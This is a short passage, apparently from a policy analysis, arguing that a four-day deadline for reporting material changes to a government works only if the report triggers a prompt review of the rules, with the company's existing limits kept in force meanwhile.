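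The four-day deadline answers the question about time well, provided the report can lead the government to change its rules. If the report goes to an office that reviews its standards once a year, the government may know within a week that its rules are out of date and still apply them for months. A designer could instead have a material change trigger an immediate review, with the company's existing limits in force until it ends.
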